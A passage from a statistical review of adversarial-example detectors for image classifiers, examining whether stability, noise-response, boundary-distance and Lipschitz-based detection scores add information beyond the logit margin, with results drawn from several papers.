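The second model should let the score's effect vary with the margin. In the example, the odds of an attack among small-margin inputs are 6 times as high when the informative detector flags an input as when it doesn't. Among large-margin inputs, they are 2.1 times as high.

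A useful score may raise the AUROC very little. In the example, the best rule based on the margin alone has an AUROC of 0.90, and adding the informative detector raises it to only 0.92. But at a false positive rate of 4%, the combined rule catches 72% of attacks, while the margin alone catches 36%. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms would care much more about this difference than about the change in AUROC.

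*One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) describes a common mistake in medical research on whether a new blood marker adds to established ones. Researchers fit models with and without the marker, then test the difference between their AUROCs on the same patients. In simulations with 500 subjects and a useless marker, this test gave a false alarm at most 0.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%. It was therefore also poor at finding useful markers. In one setting it detected a real effect 9.6% of the time, compared with 59.5% for a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether the marker improves the regression's fit.

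Vickers and colleagues recommend using the regression test to decide whether a marker adds information, and AUROCs on held-out or cross-validated data to describe how much it adds. The regression test can produce more false positives when samples are small. In simulations reported in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, the likelihood-ratio test had a false-positive rate of 10.3% with 60 subjects in one group and 30 in the other, and 5.5% with 480 in each group.

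### Covariate-adjusted AUROC

A covariate-adjusted AUROC compares each attacked input only with clean inputs of the same margin. Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio (2020), in *ROCnReg*, a software package for such analyses, define the adjusted curve as the average of the ROC curves at each value of the covariate, weighted by how often that value occurs in the diseased group. For detectors, the covariate is the margin and the attacked inputs are the diseased group. The area under the adjusted curve is

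adjusted AUROC = average over attacked inputs of (share of clean inputs at the same margin with a lower score)

with ties counting as half. Since few inputs share exactly the same margin, an analyst can use the clean inputs with the closest margins, or a model of how clean scores vary with the margin. The adjusted curve also has a practical meaning: at a false positive rate of 10%, it gives the detection rate of an operator who sets a separate threshold at each margin, so that 10% of clean inputs exceed it everywhere.

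In the example, the redundant detector's AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.50 after adjustment. The informative detector's falls from 0.82 to 0.68, a weighted average of 0.70 at small margins (90% weight) and 0.525 at large margins (10%). With weights from the clean inputs, the average would be 0.54. Because the average depends on the weights, the margin-specific values should appear beside it. *Nonparametric Covariate Adjustment for Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2009) recommends resampling to obtain intervals.

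*A new test for assessing the covariate effect in ROC curves* (2024) proposes a test of whether the pooled and adjusted curves are equal. Given enough data, the test would reject equality for both detectors in the example, because the margin affects both detectors' scores. To find out whether a score adds information beyond the margin, researchers should instead compare the adjusted curve with the curve for random guessing.

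### Shuffling attack labels within margin groups

If the score adds no information beyond the margin, it should be unrelated to the "attacked" and "clean" labels among inputs with equal margins. A permutation test checks this by sorting the inputs into narrow margin groups, shuffling the labels within each group many times, and recomputing a statistic such as the adjusted AUROC after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original, whose statistic is at least as high as the original's. Shuffling across the whole dataset would only test whether the score separates attacked from clean inputs at all, and a detector that just measures the margin would easily pass that test.

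*Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* used the same idea. It shuffled the target values only among people of the same sex in one dataset, and only among people scanned at the same site in another. It retrained the model after every shuffle, which tests whether the training procedure can find information beyond the confounder. If a detector is already trained and has scores on held-out data, shuffling the test labels is enough, and no retraining is needed.

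The groups can be as small as two. In *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) describe a version that sorts the data by the control variable, here the margin, and pairs neighbours. When a pair contains one attacked and one clean input, it counts as a win if the detector scores the attacked input higher. If the score carries no information beyond the margin, wins and losses are equally likely, so 41 wins in 60 pairs would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.003.

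However, pairs with two attacked or two clean inputs contribute nothing to the test, and there are many of them. With 100 attacked and 100 clean inputs in the 90/10 mix, only about 18 of the 100 pairs would contain one of each, and the attacked input would need the higher score in at least 13 of those for a p-value below 0.05. Larger groups use more of the data but allow larger margin differences within a group, which can produce false positives. The earlier *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) uses about n^(2/5) groups, or 16 for 1,000 inputs. Chen, Hore and Barber show that pairs lose at most a constant factor of statistical power if the distributions change smoothly with the control variable. With either pairs or larger groups, the analyst should form the groups from the margins alone, before looking at scores or labels.

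*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) describes a full confounder test that doesn't need groups. It would shuffle attack labels across all inputs but favour arrangements that put them at margins where attacks are common. The test needs an estimate of the probability of an attack at each margin, which the two-sided baseline provides, and makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. A low p-value is evidence that the margin doesn't explain all of the detector's success, but a high one may only mean that the sample was too small.

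All of these tests need some assumption about smoothness. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that when the control variable is continuous, a test that controls its false positive rate under every possible distribution has no power to detect anything. They suggest a test that, applied here, uses flexible regressions to predict the score and the attack label from the margin, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. This test uses every input, but it can miss a detector whose scores are higher for attacks at some margins and lower at others, because the two effects may cancel.

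### Plotting detection rate against margin

A plot of the detection rate at each margin is a useful check on all these numbers. It should show the shares of attacked and clean inputs flagged at the same threshold as two separate curves. For the redundant detector, the curves coincide, falling from 80% to 10%. For the informative detector, the attacked curve is the same, but the clean curve falls from 40% to 5%. The two detectors would therefore look identical without the clean curves.

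Each point on the curves also needs a confidence interval. If a detector flags 8 of 10 clean near-ties, the 95% interval for its true flag rate is 44% to 97%, which is too wide to tell whether the curves coincide.

### Where the tests mislead

After a linear adjustment for the margin, a detector can appear to add information even when its score depends only on the margin. Suppose clean inputs have logit margins spread evenly between 4 and 8, attacks leave margins of 0 or 12 equally often, and a detector scores each input by |m − 6|. A logistic regression that is linear in the margin finds no difference between the groups, but adding the score separates them perfectly, even though the score is computed from the margin. Spisak warns that partial correlation has the same weakness, even in its rank-based (Spearman) form. *ROC Analysis with Covariate Adjustment Using Neural Network Models* (2025)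 proposes using neural networks to model covariate effects that standard adjustments miss.

Saturated probabilities cause a similar error. If the stored top probability has rounded to 1 for every input, adjusting for it has no effect, and any score that tracks the size of the logits will appear to add information beyond the margin. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that imprecisely measured control variables lead to false findings of added value. These were most common in large samples with moderately reliable measurements, in some cases approaching 100%, so collecting more data doesn't compensate for a poor proxy. The analyst should use the logits instead of the probabilities, and treat any estimate of input distance with the same caution.

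The score can add information even when it correlates highly with the margin. In one of Vickers and colleagues' simulations, raising the correlation between the old and new markers from 0 to 0.5 increased the chance of detecting the new marker's contribution from 61.4% to 73.6%. When two measurements share noise, each can help cancel it in the other. The score can also depend on the margin when their correlation is low. In the example above, |m − 6| is a function of the margin but has no linear correlation with it.

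None of the tests works unless the margins of attacked and clean inputs overlap. If every attacked input has a margin below 0.5 and every clean input has one above 2, the margin-only baseline is perfect and no score can improve on it. Each narrow margin group then contains only one kind of input, so shuffling within groups changes nothing and the p-value is 1. A covariate-adjusted AUROC may still look plausible if the software extrapolates clean scores to margins where there are no clean inputs. Every result should therefore include the number of attacked inputs that have clean neighbours at similar margins.

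## Whether stability under small changes adds anything to the margin

Stability detectors alter an input slightly and flag it if the classifier's output shifts too much. The alteration may be noise, blur, compression or a second attack. When two classes nearly tie, almost any alteration can change the prediction, whether or not somebody attacked the input, so a stability score may be a slow way of measuring the margin.

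For a linear classifier with two classes, stability under random noise adds nothing to the logit margin. Suppose an input lies at distance r from the decision boundary, and a detector adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label, and this component also has standard deviation σ. The label therefore flips with probability Φ(−r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 16% for r = σ and 2.3% for r = 2σ. At a fixed noise level, the flip rate depends only on r, so it ranks inputs exactly as the logit margin does. Any further information in a stability score must come from the nonlinearity of real networks.

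### Why a flip needs a small margin or a large displacement

Kalita and Singh prove an inequality that holds for every classifier. Let Δ be the displacement, which is the list of changes in the logits when the input changes. Class 1 is again the predicted class, and it leads the runner-up by m. If the label flips, some other class j has caught up with class 1:

zⱼ + Δⱼ ≥ z₁ + Δ₁

Rearranging gives

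Δⱼ − Δ₁ ≥ z₁ − zⱼ ≥ m

because every other class trails class 1 by at least m. The square of Δⱼ − Δ₁ is at most 2(Δⱼ² + Δ₁²), since the difference between the two is (Δⱼ + Δ₁)², which can't be negative. The sum Δⱼ² + Δ₁² is in turn at most ‖Δ‖², which adds up the squared changes of all the classes. So a flip requires

m ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

With a margin of 4, the smallest displacement that can flip the label is 2.83, which occurs when the predicted class's logit falls by 2 and the runner-up's rises by 2. The film review with a probability of 0.52 needs a displacement of 0.06. At a probability of 0.95, the required displacement is about 37 times as large. But a large displacement doesn't guarantee a flip, since all the logits may rise or fall together.

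The margin can be computed from the classifier's logits, so stability can add information only through the displacement, which is how the logits move when the input changes slightly. Stability therefore improves on the logits for detecting attacks only if attacked and clean inputs with the same logits have different displacements. This is the conditional-independence criterion applied to displacements.

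Kalita and Singh also used the inequality to predict stability from the margin alone. For each of 1,000 calibration images, they measured the largest distance the logits moved under six mild changes and multiplied it by √2. They set a threshold at a high quantile of these values and certified as stable any new image whose margin exceeded it. The rule needs no labels and no altered copies of the new image. At the 5% setting, at most 5% of images should be certified and still change predicted class, provided that the new images resemble the calibration images. Over 84 runs, the rule certified 23.2% of images on average, and only 0.02% of all images were certified and changed class. The share certified ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10.

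### Stability and errors on unattacked images

The six changes were a rotation by two degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression at quality 75. Label stability is the share of these changes that do not change the predicted label. The consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the mean change in the top probability.

Kalita and Singh first tested whether these scores could separate correct from incorrect predictions on clean images. Across 201 evaluations, the consistency score did worse on average than the MSP in every model family. For pretrained convolutional networks with a new final layer, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the MSP, and ran 8 to 15 times slower. Among predictions with a top probability of at least 0.9, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, while the logit margin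 had 0.773.

They then tested the displacement at a fixed margin on the 84 runs that used pretrained networks, using the ten margin groups per run described earlier. Within these groups, a small displacement predicted a correct label with an average AUROC of 0.515, and the AUROC exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs. Adding displacement and label stability to a logistic model that already contained the margin raised the model's AUROC by 0.003.

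The earlier figure of 0.535 for label stability is slightly higher, but part of it may reflect margin differences that remain within the groups. The displacement was almost uncorrelated with the margin, so those differences would not have raised its figure.

One result contradicted the prediction Kalita and Singh made before their experiments. On networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, averaging the confidence over flipped and shifted copies of an image gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the MSP. Like ADDMU's data uncertainty, this score measures average confidence in a neighbourhood rather than disagreement between copies. So nearby inputs can give some information about errors that the output on the original image doesn't. There was no gain in a separate set of 13 models, where both scores had an AUROC of 0.865.

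The other exception was noisy images, on which networks tend to be overconfident. With four kinds of noise corruption, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blur was the most useful single change, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin, probably because blurring removes some of the noise that misled the network. But a model combining stability with the margin needed labelled examples of similar noise to benefit much from stability. When Kalita and Singh fitted it on clean data only, adding stability improved its AUROC on noisy images by 0.009.

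A stable label doesn't always have a large margin either. One network whose final layer had barely been trained gave its predicted class an average probability of only 0.255, yet 91% of its labels stayed the same under the small changes. Presumably its logits moved so little that even small margins were enough to keep the labels from changing.

### What 0.83 against 0.37 means under PGD

Kalita and Singh expected stability to help against attacks, because an attack corrupts the output used to compute the margin. The table compares their other scores with the MSP results given earlier for PGD on 14 CIFAR-10 networks. The second row is one minus the first, which is the AUROC of the same rule reversed.

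| Score | 2/255: AUROC | 4/255: AUROC | 8/255: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, low confidence is suspicious | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| MSP, high confidence is suspicious | 0.630 | 0.895 | 0.977 |
| Consistency score, all six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency score, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Shift in last-layer features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

At the smallest budget, Kalita and Singh compare an AUROC of 0.83 for the consistency score with 0.37 for confidence. Confidence does carry information about the attack, because the attacked image had the higher confidence in 63% of pairs. Reversing the rule, so that higher confidence indicates an attack, gives an AUROC of 0.63 and reduces the consistency score's advantage from 0.46 to 0.20. At 4/255 and 8/255, the reversed rule beats the consistency score.

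The 0.63 is only a lower limit on how well adversarial examples can be detected from the margin at 2/255. A small budget can easily leave some images just past the boundary and others far beyond it, so a two-sided baseline, which Kalita and Singh don't report, might do better.

There is still a good argument that the consistency score isn't detecting *small* margins here. At 4/255, the attacked images were more confident than the clean ones in about 90% of pairs, yet their labels flipped more often under the six changes (label stability alone had an AUROC of 0.774). By the inequality, the logits must move farther to flip a label when the margin is larger, so the attacked images' logits must generally have moved farther, and in directions that changed the label. Merely shrinking all the logits wouldn't flip a label, since the highest logit would stay highest.

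The stability score in the noise-only row follows the margin. With faint noise as the only change, attacked images looked *more* stable than clean ones at 4/255 and 8/255, and the AUROC fell almost as low as the MSP's. The noise was presumably too weak to disturb the attack, so the attacked images looked stable because their margins were large. The signal in the full score must come mostly from the other changes, such as blur and compression, which can partly undo an attack.

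The growing margins probably also explain why the full score gets worse as the budget rises. If so, comparing attacked and clean images at equal margins could raise the score's AUROC at 8/255 rather than lower it.

Nobody has made that comparison. Kalita and Singh ran the fixed-margin test only for errors on clean images, and they used different networks from the 14 they attacked. We therefore can't conclude from the 0.515 that stability is redundant for detecting attacks, or from the 0.83 that it adds anything at equal margins.

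One of their other results comes close by accident. They also attacked four of the networks in a way that tried to keep the prediction stable under the six changes. In the version that put most weight on stability, at 4/255, the MSP had an AUROC of 0.50 for telling correct from incorrect predictions among the attacked images, while the consistency score had 0.86. So the consistency score helped separate the two groups where a one-sided confidence rule did no better than chance. But the MSP can have an AUROC of 0.50 even if the groups differ at both extremes of confidence. Also, only 6% of these attacks changed the prediction, so the incorrect group probably includes many images that the network had got wrong before the attack.

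In the same runs, the consistency score's AUROC for separating attacked from clean images fell to 0.09. That figure seems to cover all the attacked images, most of which kept their label and so weren't adversarial examples. A version of the attack with less weight on stability is more informative, because it succeeded on 70% of images at 4/255 and 86% at 8/255. The score's AUROC was 0.67 at both budgets, down from 0.81 and 0.76, so the attacker could weaken the signal, but gave up some successful attacks to do so.

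### Noise that moves the logits back

*The Odds are Odd* reports a more specific pattern. When noise is added to an attacked image, the logits tend to move back towards the true class, while those of a clean image tend to move in no particular direction. The detector averages, over many noisy copies, the change in each other class's logit relative to the predicted class:

[zⱼ − z₁](noisy copy) − [zⱼ − z₁](original)

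It then standardises this change for each pair of classes and flags the input if any class gains too much.

Unlike a flip rate, this score subtracts the starting margin. On a linear classifier, the average change in margin under balanced noise is zero whatever the starting margin, so the score would not depend on the margin. It is therefore more likely than most stability scores to provide information beyond the margin.

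In tests on eight networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the detector flagged 93.8% to 99.9% of PGD examples and 0.2% to 1.9% of clean images. It caught 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner examples, with 4.8% false alarms. The noise usually moved the logits only part of the way toward the original label, so the detector uses the direction of movement instead of requiring the label to change.

The paper found that natural images were slightly closer to the boundary than attacked ones, with average input distances of 0.27 and 0.37, estimated with DeepFool. It concluded that a difference in distance couldn't explain the detection. This is good evidence against an explanation based on *small* distances. But the comparison uses averages, which differ, rather than images matched by distance. It doesn't rule out a detector that responds to larger distances, or to the large logit margins that PGD often leaves.

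The score could respond to large margins if noise shrinks logit differences in proportion to their size. If noise shrinks every difference by 10%, the runner-up gains 0.5 logits on the predicted class for an image with a margin of 5, and 2 logits for an image with a margin of 20. A threshold of 1 would flag only the second, more confident image, even if nobody had attacked it.

### Adversarial examples without the pattern

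Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, tested this detector on a CIFAR-10 network with two sets of adversarial examples. The first set came from a high-confidence attack with κ = 50. The second set lacked the telltale pattern because its logits resembled those of clean images both with and without noise. Both attacks fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. The noise levels in the table are standard deviations, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1.

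| Noise level | High-confidence examples: detected at 1% false positives (%) | Examples without the pattern: detected at 5% false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 96.1 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 96.9 | 0.0 |

Guessing would catch 5%, so the detector flagged the examples without the pattern less often than clean images. The reversal of the logits under noise is therefore characteristic of certain attacks, not of adversarial examples in general.

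In the last row, the noise level is 10, which pushes nearly every pixel to one end of the scale and leaves the noisy copies close to pure static. The network's output on static can hardly depend on which image lies underneath, so the detector's score amounts to a constant plus the predicted class's lead over another class in the logits computed without noise. At this noise level, the detector in effect flags unusually large logit leads, and it still caught 96.9% of the high-confidence examples.

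The detector may work differently at a noise level of 0.1, where the image remains visible. But the high detection rates there aren't evidence of a noise pattern alone, because the examples were also easy to detect from their logits. Hosseini and colleagues trained another detector, a small network that receives the logits of the original and the average logits of the noisy copies. It caught 97.8% of the high-confidence examples even at a noise level of 0.01, where the copies barely differ from the original, so it presumably relied mainly on the original's logits.

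The examples without the pattern resemble clean images in both their margins and their response to noise, so either similarity could explain their low detection rates. To find out which one does, a researcher would need examples that have margins like those of clean images but still respond to noise as ordinary adversarial examples do.

A detector trained on the new examples caught 62.7% at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 1.7% once the attack took that detector into account. After 25 rounds of retraining against such attacks, the detector still caught only 2.9%. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that no statistics of the logits can be used to detect adversarial examples. Their results on one network and a few detectors make that plausible, but don't prove it.

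### Boundaries in many directions

A detector can also map the boundaries around an input. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) moved away from each CIFAR-10 image in 1,000 random directions, and from each MNIST image in 1,568. In each direction, they recorded the distance at which the label changed and the new class. These distances are usually much larger than the input distance, because a random direction is rarely the shortest way to the boundary.

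An earlier defence takes a majority vote of the classifier's labels at 100 random points in a small region around the input. The vote restored the right label for 95% of Carlini-Wagner examples with κ = 0 on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. Against this defence, He and colleagues produced adversarial examples that kept the wrong label under small random changes, and the vote was right on only 1% of these on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. The vote had worked mainly because the earlier examples lay so close to the decision boundary.

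Their own detector is a small network that takes all the distances as input, plus measures of how much one, two or three classes dominate the surroundings. The table shows its errors when they trained and tested it on the same attack against normally trained classifiers.

| Attack | MNIST: false alarms / missed (%) | CIFAR-10: false alarms / missed (%) | ImageNet: false alarms / missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
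| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 5.3 / 3.2 | 1 / 0 |
| Examples stable under small random changes | 9.6 / 7.2 | 8.4 / 5.3 | 4 / 3 |
| FGSM | 7.0 / 12.8 | 20.0 / 32.9 | 39 / 41 |

The paper's headline accuracy of 90.4% against the stable examples is for MNIST. This figure is cautious because it is one minus the larger of the two error rates. On MNIST, no simple threshold on the smallest or the median distance accurately separated these examples from clean images, so the full set of distances and neighbouring classes holds more information than either distance alone.

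The information might not survive at equal margins, because the stable examples were still less robust to random changes than clean images, and the detector could use the remaining difference in distance. The FGSM examples lay farther from the boundary, and the detector did much worse on them, especially on ImageNet, where they resembled clean images both in distance and in neighbouring classes. The ImageNet test set included only 100 of the original images.

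A detector trained on the κ = 0 examples also missed 74.1% of the stable ones on MNIST and 56.8% on CIFAR-10. The simplest explanation is that it had learned to flag short distances. A detector trained on the stable examples missed only 0.6% of the κ = 0 ones on MNIST and 7.4% on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues didn't report the logit margins of either group, so there is no equal-margin result even for the neighbouring classes, which seem the least like a margin.

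### Attacking the input a second time

Some detectors run an attack on the input and record how hard it is to change the label. The size of the smallest successful change estimates the input distance, and the number of steps estimates it more roughly. A detector that uses either measure is therefore a margin rule. How much it can add to the *logit* margin depends on how closely the input distance and the logit margin agree in that network.

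Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, combined a second attack with a noise test. They started from the observation that natural images are hard to misclassify with random noise but easy to misclassify with a deliberate attack. Their detector rejects an input in either of two cases:

- Random noise changes the classifier's probabilities too much.
- PGD needs too many steps to change the label.

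The second test flags inputs that are too far from the boundary, contrary to the usual intuition. On the linear classifier from the start of this section, the two tests together would form a two-sided margin rule: the noise test would catch inputs that are too close to the boundary, and the second attack would catch those that are too far. On real networks the tests can differ from such a rule, because distance to the boundary in a random direction need not be correlated with distance in the worst direction.

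Of these papers, Yu and colleagues' first experiment comes closest to an equal-margin test for attacks. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, aiming for each original image's probabilities with those of the true class and the wrong class swapped. An attack that reached this target exactly would leave the same probability gap as the original had. They chose the target because driving the wrong class to near-certainty makes an example react more strongly to noise, and so easier to detect. When the attack ignored the detector, the resulting images needed about as few steps to re-attack as natural images did. Yet their probabilities changed much more under noise than those of natural images, and Yu and colleagues say the noise test separated the two groups perfectly.

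This is decent evidence that instability under noise can remain when the margins are similar. But the paper doesn't report the margins the attacks reached, and it illustrates the separation with medians and the middle 40% of each group, which can't show that the separation is perfect. The number of steps is also a coarse measure when most images need only a few.

When the attack also tried to reduce the sensitivity to noise, it succeeded, but the images moved farther from the boundary and needed more steps to re-attack. In the worst case, the combined detector therefore did better than either test alone.

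| Attack and dataset | Largest change per pixel (0–1 scale) | False positive rate (%) | Detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector, ImageNet | 0.03 | 5 | 97.6 to 98.1 |
| Unaware of the detector, ImageNet | 0.1 | 5 | 57.0 to 89.6 |
| Aware of the detector, ImageNet | 0.1 | 20 | 49.0 to 80.9 |
| Aware of the detector, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 20 | 37.4 to 99.8 |

The worst case on ImageNet, 49%, is well above the 20% that guessing would catch, but it comes with a false alarm on one in every five clean images. The change of 0.1 per pixel is also large enough to visibly distort many images.

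Yu and colleagues interpret the conflict between the two tests as a property of natural images that attackers find hard to imitate. If both tests measured only the margin, an attacker could evade them by stopping at a margin typical of clean images. Many attacks were still detected, which suggests that the tests measure something besides the margin, unless the attacks were just not good enough at meeting several goals at once. A two-sided margin baseline on the same images would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

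On CIFAR-10, a version that let the second attack, PGD, move an image to *any* other class detected none of the detector-aware attacks. Yu and colleagues attribute this to clean images whose probabilities were so close to 1 that PGD took a very long time to change their labels. To avoid flagging those images, the threshold for "too many steps" has to be so high that attacked images stay under it. In such a network, the number of steps partly reflects saturated probabilities instead of distance to the decision boundary.

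### Which signals survive at equal margins

Logit displacement is the only one of these signals that was tested directly at a fixed margin, and the test was for finding errors on clean images rather than detecting attacks. It added almost nothing to the margin. No paper here compared attacked and clean inputs within groups of similar margin, so none of these signals has been shown to help detect attacks beyond what the margin provides.

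Instability under noise, blur or compression has the best chance of adding something to the margin. In Yu and colleagues' first experiment, the instability remained even though the attack aimed for the original's probability gap. In Kalita and Singh's PGD tests, instability pointed to an attack even though the attacked images mostly had larger margins than the clean ones. The movement of logits back towards the true class is also promising, because its formula subtracts the starting margin. But the tests with very strong noise show that a high detection rate can come from excess confidence instead. The distances that He and colleagues measured are less promising, since their detector did worse on attacks that left inputs farther from the boundary.

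For a second attack, it would be more useful to compare attacked and clean inputs at equal logit margins than at equal input distances, because matching on input distance would remove most of the stability signal by design. For the other signals, a researcher could match on both.

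## When a small margin is a legitimate warning sign

Rejecting inputs whose top two classes are nearly tied can be what an operator needs, provided that no attack within the allowed budget can put the wrong class far ahead. This condition holds for networks whose logits can't move far within the budget, but not for ordinary networks, as the high-confidence attacks on image detectors showed.

### How far the budget can push the logits

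Suppose that the logits, taken together as a vector, move by at most L for each unit of ℓ₂ change in the input. L is called the Lipschitz constant. As before, let the true class lead by m₀ on the original and the wrong class by m₁ after the attack. The difference between those two logits then changes by at least m₀ + m₁ and, as in Kalita and Singh's inequality, by at most √2 times the distance the logits move. For an attack with budget ε, therefore,

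m₀ + m₁ ≤ √2 · L · ε

This is the central result of the October 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues on Lipschitz-margin detection. Since m₀ can't be negative, the wrong class can't lead by more than √2·L·ε. Rejecting every input with a logit margin up to that value therefore catches every successful attack within the budget, even if the attacker knows the rule.

For L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is 0.71. If the true class leads by 0.5 on the original input, the wrong class can lead by at most 0.21 after the attack. If the true class leads by 0.8, no attack within the budget can change the label.

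But m₁ can't be negative either, so m₀ is also at most 0.71 whenever an attack succeeds. The rule would therefore have rejected the original of every adversarial example it catches. It rejects inputs that somebody could attack, whether or not anybody has attacked them.

The linear PGD example shows how a fixed threshold fails. A rule that rejects margins below 1 catches the attack at ε = 8/255, where the wrong class leads by at most 0.14, but misses it at 20/255, where the lead can reach 4.84. A safe threshold at the larger budget would be 100 × 20/255, or 7.84, which would also reject the clean image, whose margin is only 3. For ordinary deep networks, Zhang and colleagues call the provable values of L vacuous, meaning they are too large to give a usable threshold.

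### How well the logit margin finds fragile inputs

Many networks trained to resist attacks have no useful proven value of L, but their logit margins may still indicate how close the boundary is. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if the logit margin and the input distance rank all inputs in the same order. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget ε, some threshold on the logit margin perfectly separates fragile inputs (those with an input distance of at most ε) from the rest. If two inputs are ranked in opposite orders, then at a budget between their input distances, only the input closer to the boundary is fragile. That input has the larger logit margin, so any threshold that flags it also flags the other.

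They measured how well the logit margin agreed with the input distance on 32 robustly trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They estimated the input distance for each of the 10,000 test images with a minimum-distance attack. Kendall's τ is the share of image pairs that the two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.75 means that the measures rank about 87% of pairs in the same order. The last two columns show how well the logit margin picked out images with an input distance of at most 8/255.

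| Networks | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% true positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of the 32 | 0.68 to 0.85 | 0.930 to 0.980 | 12 to 33 |
| Network from Xu and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83 |
| Network from *MMA Training* | 0.28 | 0.675 | 83 |

Oddly, both exceptions were trained with methods that try to enlarge the input distance. The network from Xu and colleagues was also among the most robust, so robustness doesn't guarantee that the logit margin is informative. For these two networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network that uses the internal features to predict the order of the input distances. This raised the AUROC to 0.937 and 0.885.

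These AUROCs measure how well the margin finds fragile *clean* images. Any adversarial example made within 8/255 is also fragile, since its input distance can't exceed the budget. If margin consistency extended to attacked inputs, a threshold that catches 95% of fragile images should catch a similar share of attacks, however long the attacker continued. This is the best case for a logit-margin rule, but it is still untested. Ngnawé and colleagues only checked adversarial examples from a minimum-distance attack, whose small logit margins are weak evidence about attacks that use the rest of the budget to raise the wrong class's logit. On one CIFAR-10 network, 99% of these margins were at most 0.06, and the rule flagged everything below 11.04, attacked or clean. They leave attackers who adapt to the rule for future work.

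### A detector based on the Lipschitz bound

Zhang and colleagues tested the certified rule on SortNet, a network designed to have a known Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10 the rule caught every successful attack within the budget, as the bound says it must. It also rejected 10.5% of clean images at an ℓ₂ budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0. (The paper's discussion gives 35–41% at 0.5, but its results table assigns those figures to the uncertified versions of the detector.)

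The paper compares this rule with a baseline that flags an image when SortNet's certified radius is below ε. At a budget of 0.3, the baseline rejected 59.0% of clean images, nearly twice as many as the paper's rule. But by the paper's formulas, the radius is m/(√2·L), where m is the image's logit margin, so the two rules should flag the same images. The difference must come from how the radius or the margin was computed, so it isn't evidence that either rule is better.

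For ordinary networks, they estimate L separately for each input. The simpler of their two detectors runs its own ten-step attack on the input, within the same budget ε. Let m be the input's margin and m′ the lead of the same class on the resulting copy, which is negative if the label flipped. The estimate is

L′ = (m − m′) / (√2 · ε)

and the detector flags the input if m + m′ ≤ √2 · L′ · ε. Substituting L′ turns the right-hand side into m − m′, and the condition becomes m′ ≤ 0. The starting margin has cancelled out, so the detector simply flags an input when its own attack can change the label.

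That makes it an input-distance rule, like the detectors that attack the input a second time. Raising the wrong class's probability isn't enough to evade such a rule. An adversarial example evades detection only if the ten-step search fails to find a label change. The other detector also moves the input to a nearby point with a high margin and uses that point in the estimate, with mostly similar results.

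On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, both detectors caught all the adversarial examples from an iterative form of FGSM at every budget in the main results. The table shows the trade-off for the simpler detector. The last column gives the success rate, before detection, of an attack that maximizes the wrong class's lead.

| ℓ₂ budget | Clean images rejected (%) | Attack success before detection (%) |
|---|---|---|
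| 0.05 | 15.3 | 11.4 |
| 0.1 | 29.5 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 74.8 | 80.7 |
| 0.5 | 92.7 | 98.5 |

The two columns stay close because both roughly measure how many images have another label within the budget. These budgets are also small. An ℓ₂ change of 0.1, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each colour value by less than half a level on the 0–255 scale. When the budget instead limited the change per pixel to 2/255, the second detector rejected 90.5% of clean images.

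Results on ImageNet were better. With a standard ResNet-50, the simpler detector caught at least 99.3% of attacks. It rejected 9.0% of clean images at a budget of 0.1 and 54.8% at 1.0. With a vision transformer at a budget of 0.1, the second detector caught every attack and rejected 3.6% of clean images, while an earlier detector based on a similar idea caught 89.5% and rejected 11.2%. At budgets of 0.5 and above, the earlier detector rejected fewer clean images than the second but still missed more attacks.

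The attack in the table's last column is also the paper's test against an informed attacker. It never evaded either detector on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, at most 2.8% of attempts both changed the label and evaded the simpler detector, and at most 0.9% evaded the other. The simpler detector's detection rate at 0.1 fell from 99.5% to 87.4%, so its search sometimes fails. Raising the wrong class's lead is the right way to test a rule based on logit margins, but a more demanding test for a detector that depends on a short search would measure how often an informed attacker can make that search fail.

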